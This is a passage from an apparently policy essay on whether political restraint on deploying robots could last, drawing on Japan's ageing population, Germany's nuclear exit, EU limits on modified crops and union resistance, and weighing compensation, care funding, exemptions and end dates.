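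Even if restraint worked, voters would not see its benefits. If no catastrophe happened, supporters would credit restraint, opponents would say there had never been any danger, and no one could prove either side right.

Demand for care would keep growing while robots were restrained. In a projection reproduced by the Association for Technical Aids, the share of Japan's population over 65 rises from 29% now to 38.7% in 2070. At each election, more voters would need help or expect to need it soon, and there would be fewer workers to pay for it.

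Exporters would add to the pressure on the government. A country without robots can import goods from foreign factories that use them, so its shoppers would hardly suffer, but its manufacturers would lose sales and ask for tariffs or permission to use robots. Unlike goods, care such as help with bathing can't be imported.

China's leaders don't face voters, but they worry about unemployment, and many young Chinese people already struggle to find work. This could make the leaders more cautious about robots in factories. If they did restrict robots, they could also lift the restrictions suddenly, without a parliamentary debate that would alert other countries.

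### Why it might hold

Societies have often given up valuable technologies out of caution. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, cites nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning among other examples, and concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people tend to assume. In her most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban probably lasted partly because no patient could know that a vaccine would have saved them. A nursing home resident who went without a robot would similarly find it hard to know how it would have helped.

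Germany's nuclear exit shows that a costly precaution can last two decades despite policy reversals. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed the first phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the plants in 2010, then reversed itself months later after the Fukushima accident. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, even though 59% of Germans polled that month thought closing them was wrong. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures that followed Fukushima cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that came from deaths caused by dirtier air, and nobody could trace those deaths to a particular decision.

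But the nuclear exit had advantages that robot restraint lacks. A mass movement and a political party had fought for it for decades, and two famous accidents had shown people what they were afraid of. The exit was also hard to reverse, since nobody can quickly rebuild a nuclear plant, whereas a government that dropped its restraint on robots could import thousands within weeks.

**Europe's limits on modified crops** have lasted even longer. The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998 and has allowed hardly any cultivation since. But European farmers kept buying imported modified soy for animal feed, so the group best able to fight the limits still had the crop it needed most. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

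These examples are better evidence that a single country can restrain a technology than that the whole world can. American farmers grew genetically modified crops while Europe refused them, and China built reactors while Germany shut its own down. Human cloning is the best case of nearly worldwide restraint without a treaty, but governments were not counting on it to relieve labor shortages in places such as nursing homes.

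Workers could supply some of the political support that the nuclear exit got from the Greens. In January 2026, after Hyundai announced its plans for the humanoid Atlas, the company's Korean union said no robot would enter the factories without its agreement. President Lee Jae-myung answered that workers couldn't escape such a huge change. American dockworkers went further and won a contract that keeps fully automated cargo machinery out of East Coast and Gulf Coast ports until 2030. Ordinary safety rules can also last once workers value them. Japan's overtime cap has lasted despite slower deliveries.

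Unions, however, are conditional allies of restraint, because their members want secure jobs and higher pay, and a company might win their consent by offering both. Marciniak recommends sharing the gains from AI through collective bargaining, taxes and social protection, none of which requires slowing AI down. Jacobin's *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* makes a similar case from the left. It takes seriously the fear that robots will weaken workers' bargaining power, but argues for democratic control of the machines. Its example is Japan Airlines, which is using humanoids to load cargo at Haneda airport because it can't find enough workers. Fear of losing a job is a weaker reason to oppose robots where there are more jobs than workers.

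Unions are also present at only some of the companies that matter for AI safety. Samsung Electronics has a large union that represents many chip workers and went on strike in 2024, but TSMC has none.

Economy-wide restraint would probably last for its first few years in most of these countries, because few people would miss the benefits it withheld. It would be much less likely to last if people saw better care abroad for ten years.

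### What could make it last longer

Governments have several ways to reduce opposition, but each would satisfy different losers.

| Measure | Whom it would satisfy | Who would still object |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for robot makers | Makers and their investors | Frail people, relatives, firms short of workers |
| More money for care | Frail people, relatives, care workers | Taxpayers, premium payers, employers who lose staff to care |
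| A fixed end date | Investors and employers who can wait | People too old to wait, workers who gain from scarcity |
| Exemptions for care, homes and farms | Frail people, relatives, farmers | Factories, builders, logistics firms |

Compensation has worked before. After losing in court, the German government agreed in 2021 to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion for closing their reactors early. But those companies owned plants, while robot makers would mostly lose profits they hoped to make. If Japanese firms earned a 10% profit on the ¥20 trillion of business the government wants them to have by 2040, full compensation would cost ¥2 trillion a year. A government could more reasonably repay what firms had already spent and keep funding work that restraint didn't affect. For example, most of Noetra's plans until fiscal 2028 involve models for text, images, video and audio, which would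 be useful without robots.

**Care funding** would reach the people with the most to lose, but it would have to start before families noticed what they were missing. Closing Japan's care gap through higher pay would cost about ¥3.6 trillion a year, roughly what a 1.5-point increase in the consumption tax would bring in. Japanese parties have lately been campaigning to cut that tax. Each pay raise would also make robots look cheaper by comparison, giving the finance ministry a stronger reason to end the restraint.

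Exempting care robots would remove the opponents voters sympathize with most, and Europe's experience with soy suggests that this can keep a rule in place for decades. Factories and logistics account for 38% of the robots in Japan's 2040 target, compared with 7% for care, so a government could exempt every nursing home and still withhold far more robots than it allowed. The remaining opponents would be companies with money and good access to ministers, but they could not point to elderly people going without care.

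**A fixed end date** would help investors plan and make the first vote easier to win, but it could also end restraint at the wrong time. In 1994, the U.S. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The time limit helped the bill pass, but the ban expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Supporters of robot restraint could avoid that by tying its end to a test of whether developers can control their AI systems. Robot makers would then object that they couldn't plan for an unknown date, and an 88-year-old wouldn't know whether to wait for a robot.
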